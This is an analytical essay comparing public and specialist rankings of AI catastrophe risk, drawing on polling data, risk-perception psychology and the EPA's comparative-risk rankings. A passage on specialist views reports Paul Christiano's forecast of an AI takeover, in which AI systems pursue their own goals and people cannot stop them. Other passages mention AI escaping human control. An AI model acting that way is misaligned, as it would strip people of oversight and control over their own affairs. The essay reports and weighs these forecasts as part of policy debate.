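# Should public threat rankings constrain how AI risk is prioritised?

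## What does the public's low ranking of AI consist of, and what could it constrain?

A threat ranking orders dangers by how likely, serious or urgent people judge them to be. Many AI risk specialists, who study AI catastrophe professionally, rank it at or near the top of the world's dangers, while the public usually ranks war, climate change, disease or the cost of living above it. AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. The term excludes lost jobs, fake videos and leaked personal data, although many people think of these first when a pollster mentions AI.

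Money, attention and legislative time are limited, so someone has to decide how much of each to devote to AI risk. Expert override means setting priorities by specialist judgment where it conflicts with the public's ranking. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the public's low ranking of AI consists of, and the polls are less clear about this than their headlines suggest.

The American magazine The Argument reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Another way to combine the two answers is that 25% of voters said extinction was likely and left AI off their list.

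By subtraction, about 2% of voters both called extinction from AI likely and put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7% of the people who think extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes such small figures unreliable, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue. Most voters who put AI in their top two did not call extinction likely, so they presumably ranked it there because of something else about AI.

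The headline's claim that voters "don't care" goes further than the data. A voter who can pick only two issues and picks prices and health care may still care a good deal about a third. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits their explanation, but it concerns jobs, and nobody can experience extinction first-hand in the same way.

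### Four things a low ranking can mean

"The public ranks AI low" can be a claim about estimated likelihood, worry, salience or policy support. These diverge in almost every survey that covers more than one of them, though people often treat them as measures of a single attitude.

Estimated likelihood is how probable people think an outcome is, and worry is how much the prospect troubles them. In August 2025 YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that between 45% and 66% of people in each expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, yet 67–80% of those in work were not worried about their current job. People can expect a harm and assume that it will fall on someone else. Worry can also be more common than the expectation of harm. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten of the UK public were worried about AI's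 economic impacts, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about or vote on, as distinct from what they believe about it. Questions about salience make people choose between issues, so even the top answers get low percentages. When pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem during the US strikes on Iran in 2026, the economy came first with only 16%, according to Ipsos' *Global Affairs*. War and foreign conflicts came second at 14%, up 13 points from February. Events caused that rise, since few people can have changed their view of how bad war is by that much in so short a time.

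Policy support, the share of people who favour a measure when asked about it directly, involves no such choice, because a respondent can favour every measure on the questionnaire. *Existential threats*, by The Elders (a group of former world leaders), summarises an August 2024 poll of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. In that poll, 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. But 65% supported more international governance of AI, so at least 5% of respondents supported it without seeing AI as a significant threat. Support of this kind may or may not amount to a mandate, meaning public authorisation strong enough to justify a policy's costs and its content.

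### Where the public places AI

The broadest recent ranking comes from a GlobeScan poll of nearly 32,000 people in 33 markets, conducted in July and August 2025 and published in April 2026. Respondents said how serious they found each of a list of global problems, and then which were most important to address. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty* reports that only war and conflict, climate change, and extreme poverty scored high on both questions. War tended to lead in Europe, climate change often led in Asia-Pacific, and extreme poverty was especially prominent in North America and in many African, Latin American and Middle Eastern markets. Trellis' *The top 3 threats for people globally*, which covers the same data, notes that the dangers of AI did not reach the top group.

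The two-question design shows at which question an issue loses support. Many people call public health risks and weak governance serious, but fewer choose them as the most urgent. An issue can therefore rank outside the top group even when people are quite concerned about it.

GlobeScan's survey covered global problems in general, while Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed the British public specifically about extinction. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting to match the adult population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and a quarter cosmic events such as asteroids. 9% named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters.

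That was in the summer of 2024, and the question format affected the answers. When YouGov gave Britons a list to pick from in 2023, 17% chose AI, nearly twice the unprompted share, even though respondents seem to have picked fewer items overall. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% choosing it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Elsey and Moss guessed that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the idea plausible, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly. If either guess is right, the 9% understates how many people would take the danger seriously if someone raised it. But AI still ranks well below nuclear war when people choose from a list. In YouGov's nine-country survey, 9–16% picked AI among their top three causes of extinction, and 53–65% picked nuclear war.

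By contrast, when the British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in mid-2026, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson reported in June, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, that this put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

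AI is rising in the public's rankings, and it does not rank low everywhere or on every question. By September 2026 AI risk seemed "to have gone mainstream", according to *AI Risks* (2026) from the Clark Center Forum, whose centre polls economists. It is harder to tell how much AI has risen, because the surveys differ in wording, countries and time horizon. A question about the next five years may prompt people to name threats that are still on their way, whereas a question about top issues may prompt them to name what is pressing now. On extinction, AI's share in YouGov's list questions had not grown between 2023 and August 2025. That may well have changed since, but the Public First result cannot show whether it has, because "AI development" covers so much.

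Any ranking that lists "AI" as a single item is hard to interpret, because the label covers many different fears. The leading fears in the Public First poll were job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors, and only some of that is fear of catastrophe. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the public's main concerns were misinformation, job displacement and data privacy, and that fewer people worried about dangers to human civilisation. AI could rank first among the world's worries because of unemployment alone, which would not show that the public had come to share specialists' view.

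Expectations of AI also differ by country. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. These answers measure optimism rather than how people rank AI among other threats, but they make it hard to speak of a single public view.

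### Where specialists place it

The classic specialist ranking is a table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. It gives his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord restated the main figures as 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with ours). He judged that since the book, climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but that none of the numbers had changed much.

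Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. One reason he did not rate nuclear war higher was that he knew of no established scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction. Someone who tells GlobeScan that war is the most important problem to address is therefore not contradicting him. The British answers about extinction come much closer to contradicting him, because six times as many people named climate change as named AI, while Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from climate change.

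Ord says each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Even if his AI figure is three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI is still about eleven times as dangerous as climate change. Errors of that size would erase its lead over pandemics. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a largely admiring blog post, questioned whether anyone can be so precise on such a subject and suggested that uncertainty about orders of magnitude may remain appropriate. It is also unclear which AI dangers the 1 in 10 includes, since Ord discusses deliberate misuse and a gradual shift of power to machines as well as a system that seizes control.

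An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was around 15%. That is higher than Ord's figure, even though it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period. The most common answer was about 1%, and people often give odd percentages when they have never thought about a question, so the 15% deserves little weight as a forecast. But it makes the low ranking hard to interpret as a settled public belief that the chance is tiny.

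Specialists' warnings have become more urgent since Ord wrote. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and developed the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports his figure for the next year alone, a risk of the size that Ord had spread over a century.

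Christiano also made a ranking claim, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This could be true even if the probability were well under half, because AI would only have to be more likely to kill them than heart disease or any other single cause. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected the technology to take off fairly gradually and turn out safe, which gives his alarm some extra weight. But he is one specialist, and specialists disagree widely about these probabilities.

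Surveys of "experts" need the same care as surveys of the public, because the experts are often not AI risk specialists. In a survey by the insurer AXA (2025), a panel of insurance professionals from its own staff and networks ranked AI and big data fourth among future risks. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had become the experts' top concern a year later, ahead of climate change. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries and found that concern about AI had risen sharply, but failure to act on climate change still ranked first of 28 risks. Broad panels of professionals thus seem to be more concerned about AI than the public but less than people like Christiano, and their concern appears to be rising.

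### What a ranking could constrain

If the low ranking is real, at least for AI catastrophe, it could constrain people who want to give the danger high priority in four ways: as evidence about the risk, as a limit on legitimate authority, as a limit on what is feasible, and as a guide to communication. Arguments about public opinion often switch between these without saying so. For example, a critic might start by saying that voters do not want the danger prioritised and then conclude that it is exaggerated, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

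A ranking is evidence of how large the danger is only if people's judgments track the truth to some extent. The relevant measure is how likely people think the danger is, and salience is almost useless for this purpose. The quarter of US voters who expect extinction but leave AI out of their top two are not giving evidence that the risk is small. If their answers are evidence of anything, they suggest the opposite. Most people have also had little information on which to base a judgment. In the five-country poll that The Elders summarised, 29% reported little or no knowledge of AI risks.

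Authority is about who may decide. If a policy involves public money, coercion or large sacrifices, the people who bear those burdens have a claim to a say, and they could still be entitled to refuse the policy even if they have misjudged the probability of harm from AI. Their support for policies and the priority they would give AI relative to other uses of the same resources therefore matter much more here than their likelihood estimates.

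Feasibility is whether a policy can pass and survive. Elsey and Moss gave this as one reason to study public perceptions, which may affect "the viability and palatability of AI policy proposals". Legislators watch salience closely because a policy that voters favour but never vote on is easy to drop. But feasibility can change faster than the danger does. Jain compared AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had ended it. Yank-Jacobs worried that the event that raises AI's salience will be a crisis.

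Forecasts of what voters would accept after such an event are also unreliable. In a poll by The Argument, voters said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, replied that people have not thought through what this means, and that an income of $15,000 a year is a different policy from one of $50,000. Although a low ranking today is a fair guide to what a legislature will do this session, it is a poor guide to what the legislature might do after a disaster.

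For communication, a ranking shows which beliefs an audience already holds and which it lacks. Telling voters that AI might end humanity adds little for the quarter who already agree but rank other things first. People who have never thought of AI as an extinction risk may only need to hear the idea raised. Worry and salience are the most useful measures for this purpose, and a speaker who uses them need not share the audience's beliefs.

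How much each of these matters depends on who is acting. For a researcher estimating the danger, the public's view matters little except as evidence. Unpopularity doesn't affect whether a model of AI takeover is correct, and choosing to study the subject coerces nobody. Public funding changes that slightly, since taxpayers then have some say in which questions get money. Feasibility matters once the researcher starts designing policy, because a scheme that no parliament would pass is of limited use.

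Feasibility counts heavily for donors because they have to ask what a grant would achieve. Low salience makes a campaign for new laws harder to win, but it may also mean that few others are funding the work. That would make the problem more neglected, meaning that it receives few resources relative to its size and so each additional unit achieves more. Specialists' rankings do not settle where to give either, even for a donor who accepts them. MichaelA pointed out that Ord's estimates cover the scale of each danger but not how tractable or neglected it is. Authority applies more loosely to donors than to governments because the money is their own, though large gifts can shift public policy.

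The limit on authority applies most to officials. Even a minister who fully accepts Christiano's estimate is spending public money under powers the public granted, and has to justify taking funds from hospitals or defence to citizens who would not have chosen to do so. The minister also risks a backlash, meaning a loss of support caused by the policy itself. But where people favour a rule without ranking the danger high, officials may have more room to act than a list of top issues suggests.

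The authority of the public's ranking barely constrains advocates. Trying to change the ranking is an ordinary part of democratic life, and AI's low position is no reason for them to keep quiet. The ranking helps them decide what to say, but it also creates a temptation to argue from whatever the audience already fears, whether or not that is their real reason.

One person can hold several of these positions. Christiano is a researcher who used to be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, specified that he was speaking as a private citizen when he set out his views on a podcast that November. His estimate of the danger would be the same in any of these roles, but what he could properly do about it without the public's agreement would depend on the role.

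## Do public rankings contain values that expert risk estimates leave out?

Two people can agree on how many deaths a danger will probably cause and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing them. One may think, for example, that people who never accepted a risk deserve more protection than people who chose it. If the public ranks AI low because of a value judgement like this, better information about the danger would not change the ranking, and specialists could not dismiss it as a mistake. The ranking carries much less weight if people misjudge the danger or have hardly thought about it.

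Psychologists and legal scholars have argued about this for decades, mostly over nuclear power, pesticides and toxic waste. The argument became practical in the late 1980s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency found that its experts and the public ranked environmental problems very differently.

### How people rate hazards

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the psychometric model, which is now the standard method. Researchers give people a list of hazards and have them score how risky each one is, then how it rates on qualities such as how new or dreadful it seems. Statistical analysis shows which qualities go with high risk scores.

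*Rating the Risks* describes a study in which a group of experts and three groups of lay people (League of Women Voters members, students and Active Club members) ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and rated surgery, swimming and X-rays more risky than the lay groups did.

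The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' average scores followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean deaths per year. Lay scores followed the estimates only moderately.

Some of the difference came from what people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The dispute over nuclear power was therefore partly a factual one about rare disasters, which an annual average obscures.

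The rest seemed to come from the qualities. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the nine that the early studies used: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it has effects, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether they dread it, and how severe the consequences are. Many of these are correlated. For instance, hazards that people face voluntarily also tend to seem familiar and controllable. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated scores, has repeatedly produced a "dread" factor and an "unknown" factor, and often a third for the number of people exposed. Roughly, a hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on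 the unknown factor if it seems new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from scores for dread and lethality, plus people's own guesses at deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk scores.

### Values, mistakes or rationalisations

Slovic concluded that lay people have a "rival rationality". They count deaths but give extra weight to deaths from involuntary, uncontrollable or unfairly distributed risks, and to deaths in future generations. On this view, experts who look only at the death toll leave these values out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Richard Pildes had earlier defended a similar position, that people reasonably care about consent, fairness and who bears the harm. But Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review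 of Slovic's collected papers, argued that most of the gap between lay and expert judgements came from factual error.

He pointed out that the experimenters, not the respondents, wrote the list of qualities. People given a scale for dread will give high scores to the things they fear, but this doesn't show that dread produced the fear. Some of the rankings were also hard to explain by any quality on the list. Out of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, although people take up both by choice. Pesticides ranked seventh and X-rays 30th.

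Sunstein's most direct evidence was that people get death tolls wrong. In one of Slovic's studies, participants learned that about 50,000 Americans died each year in motor accidents and then estimated the deaths from forty other causes. They guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein attributed these errors to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tornadoes come to mind easily because they make the news, which diabetes rarely does.

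He wrote that experts who consider only the number of lives are "genuinely obtuse", and that policy should include people's values "to the extent that they can survive a process of reflection". This standard seems right to me. It is demanding because it excludes any preference that a person would drop after thinking about it.

Howard Margolis, a public policy scholar at the University of Chicago, doubted that the rated qualities cause the fear. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997), he noticed that a list of 19 qualities that supposedly raise or lower public concern omitted expected deaths, even though people who worry about nuclear waste say first that it is dangerous. He suspected that the fear comes first and that people then use the qualities to justify it. The list is long enough to justify nearly any fear. People can cite identifiable victims as a reason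 for concern, or cite uncertainty or delay when the victims can't be identified.

Margolis attributed the fear to what people notice. Someone who sees a danger but not the cost of avoiding it thinks "better safe than sorry", and someone who sees the benefits but not the danger thinks "waste not, want not". People weigh the two only when they notice both, and they are indifferent when they notice neither. In one of his examples, which Sunstein repeated, parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts considered the risk small, and then turned against removal when it closed the schools for weeks. The parents had learned nothing new about asbestos, and their values had probably not changed. This case shows that a strong public demand can quickly fail Sunstein's test of reflection, although a few chosen cases cannot establish a general theory.

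The same mechanism can make people too relaxed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that, across many technologies, people who consider something useful also tend to consider it safe. In Slovic's experiments, telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks, although a useful technology can still be dangerous.

In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues called Sunstein's model of the public the "irrational weigher" and proposed a "cultural evaluator" instead. In their model, people form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their view of how society should be. A dispute over nuclear power or guns is then partly about whose way of life the law endorses, and expert cost-benefit analysis removes those values along with any errors. They conceded that excluding these values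 might be the best argument for leaving risk to experts, because a law that takes sides between cultures is divisive and illiberal.

Expert estimates also contain values. Ann Bostrom pointed out in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that an expert has to decide whether "risk" means the worst possible outcome, the average loss or something else, and whether to count infertility and stress as well as cancer. University scientists tended to see greater risks from nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants did. Specialists in AI risk make similar choices. Ord counts only the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths over the next ten years could accept all of his facts and arrive at a different order.

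### What Americans' priorities follow

Sunstein suggested testing his claims by finding out whether people know roughly how many die from each hazard, and whether their concern follows their estimates. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, later ran a survey that comes close to this. For *Priorities for Preventive Action*, 3,000 Americans compared pairs of risks from a list of 100, ranging from cancer and car accidents to asteroid strikes and extraterrestrials. Each person made 60 comparisons, in four blocks of 15. In one block, they might choose which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, and in another, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, or which it should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

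People knew the death tolls fairly well. They chose the deadlier risk 72% of the time, and across the 100 risks the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. Education and party made hardly any difference to accuracy. But perceived harm only weakly predicted what people wanted the government to spend money on. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each rating while holding the others constant, harm had a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.41 for unfairness to victims, 0.34 for government responsibility, and 0.18 for an expectation that the problem would get worse.

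Respondents ranked terrorism, for example, 51st for deaths, about level with tornadoes and bicycle accidents, but third as a spending priority. They ranked it second for both unfairness and government responsibility. The spending order was nearly the same when they were asked how to spend an extra $1 billion, so they did not want the money simply because existing programmes were keeping the death toll down.

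This is strong evidence against Sunstein's explanation for everyday hazards, but it doesn't refute it. The survey measured whether people could rank risks, and someone can do that well while being wildly wrong about the numbers, as Slovic's participants were. Friedman replies that the errors would have to be enormous to matter. Even a voter who believed that terrorists killed 10,000 Americans a year would still be ranking terrorism above many things that kill more.

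It is harder to answer Margolis's objection that people may call terrorism unfair because they already want the government to fight it. Friedman argued that if respondents had adjusted their beliefs about harm to suit their priorities, those beliefs would have been less accurate than they were. This argument defends the measure of harm, but it doesn't extend to judgments of unfairness, which have no correct answer to check against. Friedman also accepted that voters might use these judgments to justify policies they support for other reasons.

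Kahan's theory fits some hazards well, such as climate change, which Democrats ranked sixth for spending and Republicans ranked 69th. The overall rank of 38th reflects neither party's view. But on a typical risk the parties' rankings were only 12 places apart. They also gave unfairness and responsibility about the same weight, though they disagreed about which dangers have those qualities.

AI ranked 88th for spending. The paper's references stop in 2017, so the ranking doesn't measure current opinion, but the pattern of answers shows how a low ranking can arise. The table below uses the regression weights to compare AI with nuclear war, which ranked 21st.

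| Rating | Nuclear war | AI | Difference | Weight | Effect on priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair to victims | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Government responsibility | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Likely to get worse | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Harm in the past year | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

These effects add up to 0.38, close to the actual gap in spending priority of 0.40. Unfairness and responsibility account for almost all of that total, so at first glance Americans seem to have ranked AI low because of their values.

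I doubt that AI's low unfairness score expresses a moral view about AI catastrophe, because respondents also ranked AI 97th for the harm it could do in a particularly disastrous year, well below arthritis. Someone who believes that has no AI catastrophe in mind, and so no victims whose treatment could seem unfair. Asteroid strikes came 94th for unfairness, although nobody could be less to blame than their victims, while tornadoes came 41st. Nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments were also near the bottom and, as with AI and asteroids, hardly anyone can picture a person they have hurt. The unfairness score seems to depend on whether people can imagine the harm, which is partly a matter of fact and attention rather than moral judgement.

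If low rankings generally reflected ignorance, information should change them. In *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018) asked lay people and experts to read detailed descriptions of 28 hazards related to food and everyday items, rank them, discuss their group's average ranking and then rank them again. The rankings before and after discussion were highly correlated. A separate group of lay people who received no information ranked the hazards in much the same order as those who had read the descriptions. Lay people and experts still differed significantly on 18 of the 28 hazards.

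That fits the view that lay rankings express something more stable than a lack of facts, but it doesn't show that they express a value. Trust and confidence were important predictors of the lay rankings, and distrust of whoever manages a hazard can be a reasonable judgment or a prejudice. Rankings of food hazards are also likely to be stable because people have eaten all their lives and have opinions about food before the study begins. Few people already have a comparable view of what would happen if an AI system escaped human control.

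### How likely would extinction have to be?

Friedman's respondents could learn about most risks from the people around them, since almost everyone knows somebody who has had cancer or a car accident, but nobody can learn about human extinction that way. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies of what 2,147 participants in the United States and China think about extinction. The median American put the chance of it happening this century at 5%, but people said the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority.

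The participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources, and they saw it as one of several important issues. So someone who doesn't rank extinction first may still want much more spent on preventing it than governments spend now.

People who nearly agree about the danger can still rank it differently because their thresholds differ. Suppose a citizen puts the chance of extinction at 5% and has a threshold of 30%, while a specialist puts it at 10% and has a threshold of 2%. The specialist ranks prevention first and the citizen does not. Neither ranking would change if one accepted the other's estimate, because both estimates are above the specialist's threshold and below the citizen's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2 and their thresholds by a factor of 15, so arguing only about forecasts would leave out most of their disagreement.

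It would be too quick to call the threshold a value, though. Suppose that *p* is the probability of extinction, *L* is how bad extinction would be, *r* is the share of the risk that a given budget would remove, and *V* is the most good that the same budget could do elsewhere. Prevention should come first when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *V*. The threshold is then:

*p* = *V* / (*r* × *L*)

A person can have a high threshold because their values lead them to see extinction as less bad than the specialist does (a lower *L*), perhaps because they give no weight to people who have not been born. They can also have a high threshold because they doubt that spending would achieve anything (a lower *r*), which is a factual question that specialists may know more about. The value of the alternatives, *V*, involves both value judgements and factual beliefs.

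A threshold of 30% is hard to explain by values alone, unless those values are unusual. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance means 2.4 billion. A citizen who cared only about people now living, and who thought money could remove a good part of the risk, would have a strong reason to act well below 30%. So the typical citizen probably doubts that prevention works, gives less weight to speculative deaths than to certain ones, or has not done this calculation. Some people give speculative deaths less weight after careful thought, but those who have not done the calculation might change their minds on reflection.

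The evidence on whether public judgments about extinction would change is mixed. Coleman and colleagues found that reason-based interventions did little to move judgments about the relative importance of preventing extinction, which is a reason to treat those judgments as real commitments. But Future of Life Institute's *the psychology of existential risk* (2019), which describes earlier experiments, concluded that lay views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable". People compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and extinction. Most saw a greater loss between the first and second outcomes than between the second and third, because they were thinking about immediate harm. Fairly small changes to the question led more of them to think about the long-term future, and it became the main consideration for most when they assumed it would be extraordinarily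 long and good.

Both findings may be right because they are about different judgments. The wording could strongly affect how bad a person thinks extinction is without changing their view that health care and poverty matter as much. But if *L* changes with the wording and the threshold does not, people are probably not deriving the threshold from how bad they think extinction would be. The threshold may be closer to a general sense that no single issue should dominate.

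The percentages are also rough. In the earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI alone was about 15%, three times the figure that Coleman and colleagues found for all causes together. The surveys differed in wording and sample, but if the public had a settled view, its estimate for one cause would not be higher than its estimate for all causes.

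### The features of AI that should raise concern

If Slovic is right about what the public values, AI catastrophe should rank higher with the public than its expected death toll alone would suggest. Exposure would be involuntary, since people who never used AI would die too. The technology is new, its builders understand its inner workings poorly, and experts disagree widely about the danger. The companies that develop it and their investors collect much of the profit while everybody shares the risk, which is clearly an unfair distribution. The harm would also be irreversible, man-made and beyond its victims' control. AI catastrophe has roughly a dozen of the 19 qualities on the list that Margolis examined.

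A few of the qualities would instead lower concern about AI. No AI accident has killed people on a large scale, the victims are statistical rather than identifiable, and the benefits are plain to anyone who uses a chatbot at work. Margolis's account predicts low concern when people can see the benefits but not the catastrophe, and so does the tendency to think useful things are safe. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which applied psychometric methods to uses of AI, noted that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Someone thinking about a chatbot that drafts emails has no reason to consider whether humanity consented to it.

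The British surveys on extinction fit this explanation, since nearly twice as many people chose AI from a list as named it unprompted. If people had weighed the danger and decided it mattered less than others, seeing AI on a list would not have made so much difference.

Still, the quarter of US voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction "likely" but left AI out of their top two issues were aware of the danger and ranked it low anyway. "Likely" presumably means well over 30%, so by the standard that Coleman and colleagues found, these voters should put AI first. Perhaps they think nothing can be done, which would make *r* close to zero. They may not quite believe what they told the pollster. Or they may think that feeding and treating people today should come before preventing even a probable catastrophe, a value that specialists' estimates would leave out.

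Existing polls cannot show whether people rank AI low because of their values or because of what they believe about the risk. ORI's *The End of the World*, a US project on public views of extinction that began in May 2025, calls the scientific literature on the subject "scanty". A better survey would describe the catastrophe to respondents, give its probability, and state what prevention would cost and how much of the risk it would remove, before asking where the risk should rank. If respondents still ranked AI low, their disagreement with specialists would be about values, and a better forecast could not settle it.

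## Is it consistent to overrule the public both when it fears too much and when it fears too little?

Where the public and experts disagree about facts rather than values, experts have a better claim to decide which dangers come first. When experts overrule the public, they rarely do so only to tell people to worry less. In the late 1980s, for example, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that several of the hazards the public feared most were minor, and that some hazards few people worried about were serious.

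### The EPA's rankings

For the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), agency head Lee Thomas asked about 75 senior managers and staff to compare 31 environmental problems. They rated each problem separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They counted only the risk that remained after existing controls, and relied on their collective judgement where data were missing.

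*EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987), from the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, summarised the results. Staff rated indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and other indoor air pollution as high risks to health. The agency gave both little attention and put much of its effort into abandoned hazardous waste sites, leaking underground tanks and municipal dumps, which staff rated relatively low. Polls showed high public concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming. The agency's spending followed public concern. In 1987 it spent several billion dollars on cleaning up waste and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change.

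Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked a panel of outside scientists to check this work. In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), they explained that budgets had come to follow public opinion because people told Congress what worried them, Congress passed laws about it, and the agency spent its money as those laws required. The board declined to rank all the problems in a single list, but it rated climate change, ozone depletion and the loss of habitats and species as high ecological risks, and oil spills and groundwater pollution as low ones.

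*Comparing perceptions of risk* compares the board's priorities with a US poll from March 1990. 66% of Americans called hazardous waste sites very serious and 60% said the same of oil spills, but neither was a priority for the board. The board did prioritise indoor air pollution and radon, which only 22% and 17% of Americans called very serious. The public and the board agreed on ozone depletion, which 60% of Americans thought very serious.

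### Objections to letting experts reset the order

Some of the doubts came from the scientists themselves. The board's health subcommittee questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available, and the full committee thought most of the 31 problems were too broad to rank with confidence. The ranking also depends on how the problems are divided into categories. In *Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt described a survey of 56 people at a 1996 conference on the method, most of them professionals or students in the field. When asked to sort 24 risks into three equal tiers, 64% put surface water pollution in the top tier. The 1987 study had split it into six categories and, by Hammitt's account, rated none of them high. He saw no principled way to choose between using one category and using six.

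His respondents disagreed even about hazardous waste, the standard example of an exaggerated fear. Of those who ranked it, 31% put it in the top group, 45% in the middle and 24% in the bottom.

Spending on a risk can also lower its rating, which then makes the spending look unnecessary. The 1987 task force noted that some risks might be low because the agency was already working on them. It rated the risks with controls in place, so its ratings could not show what would happen if the agency spent the money elsewhere.

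Others objected that adding up harms doesn't show who suffers them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan supported risk-based priorities, but in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) he pointed out that cuts in acid rain would burden Appalachian coal miners far more than the average citizen. He also noted that poor people were said to be more exposed to pollution than the affluent. The board accepted this kind of argument. It wrote that science "should not be the sole determinant of environmental policy" and that public perceptions often reflect values such as justice, which research on lay judgement partly supports.

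The rankings had little immediate effect on the agency's priorities, according to its former deputy administrator Al Alm. But people who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test later used *Unfinished Business* to argue their case.

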